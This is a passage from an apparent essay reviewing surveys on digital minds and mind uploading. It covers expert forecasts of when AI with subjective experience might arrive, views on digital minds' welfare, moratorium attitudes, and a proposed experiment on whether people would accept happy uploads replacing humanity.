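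Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important. The median probability for 2040 varied with occupation. It was about 50 per cent among both AI specialists and digital minds researchers, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among professional forecasters. The forecasters' figure is unreliable because there were only seven of them, but a sample with more forecasters might have produced a much later median date. However, a larger survey of AI researchers, which Caviola helped to run, and a survey of the US public also found a median date of 2050 for AI with subjective experience. The date may therefore depend little on how the 67 respondents were chosen, although all three groups could be wrong in the same way.

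The respondents thought brain simulations were the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience, but that the first digital minds would probably be AIs made with machine learning. The second view fits the neuroscientists' median estimate of 2125 for human brain emulation.

For the questions about welfare, Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system built by 2040. Respondents disagreed on whether digital minds would have more good experiences than bad ones, but leaned slightly towards good. Optimists said that designers could aim for happiness and that digital minds might be able to modify themselves. Pessimists expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. These answers do not settle whether uploads would live well, because an upload would begin with human needs and attachments and would not go through such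 training.

The uncertainty matters because the number of digital minds could grow quickly. The median respondent expected digital minds to collectively have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. Most doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total in the first decade. If they are right, the earliest large claims on resources would come from the number of digital minds, and the super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom describe would come later, if at all.

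The specialists were divided on whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, and leaned slightly in favour. Among members of the public who have an opinion, two thirds support an outright ban on sentient AI. The specialists may be less keen because they saw drawbacks to waiting. Some argued that a delay might mean creating digital minds later, when more was at stake.

### The question these surveys leave out

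None of these studies tested whether people would accept happy uploads replacing humanity. Laakasuo's participants judged one man's decision, and Thornton's considered their own future. The AIMS respondents said whether they wanted certain technologies, but not what they would think of a world those technologies had taken over.

The utopian version of the extinction experiment comes closest to testing attitudes to digital successors, but the happy future it describes is for surviving humans. Participants read that if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost too. Their answers could reflect a wish for happy lives, for the survival of culture or for the survival of humans. Digital successors might provide happy lives and preserve culture even if humans died out.

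A better experiment would add a fourth outcome, in which humans die out and conscious, happy uploads carry on human culture. If people judged this almost as good as human survival, they would presumably care most about happiness and culture. If they judged it as bad as an empty world, they would agree with Finneron-Burns that humanity needs human bodies. The researchers could also vary whether the last humans died violently or chose not to have children, because horror at the killing might otherwise hide what people thought of the successors.

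Even in a well-designed study, respondents would be judging beings that nobody has met. Science fiction fans approve of uploading more than other people do. Familiarity with the idea may make it more acceptable, but people who already like it may also seek out such stories. Chalmers expects doubts about uploads to fade once people have uploaded friends and relatives, so opinions could then be very different from today's.

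A stable majority would not show that replacement was right or wrong either. Disgust may lead people to condemn uploading, but it is not evidence that uploading harms anyone. Enthusiasts' approval is no better as evidence, since they may simply be harder to disgust. Laakasuo and his colleagues initially found that people with a more rational thinking style were more favourable to uploading, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for attitudes to purity.

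Public opinion matters more directly when a plan depends on consent, as Shiller's does. A majority of Americans oppose uploading even one mind.
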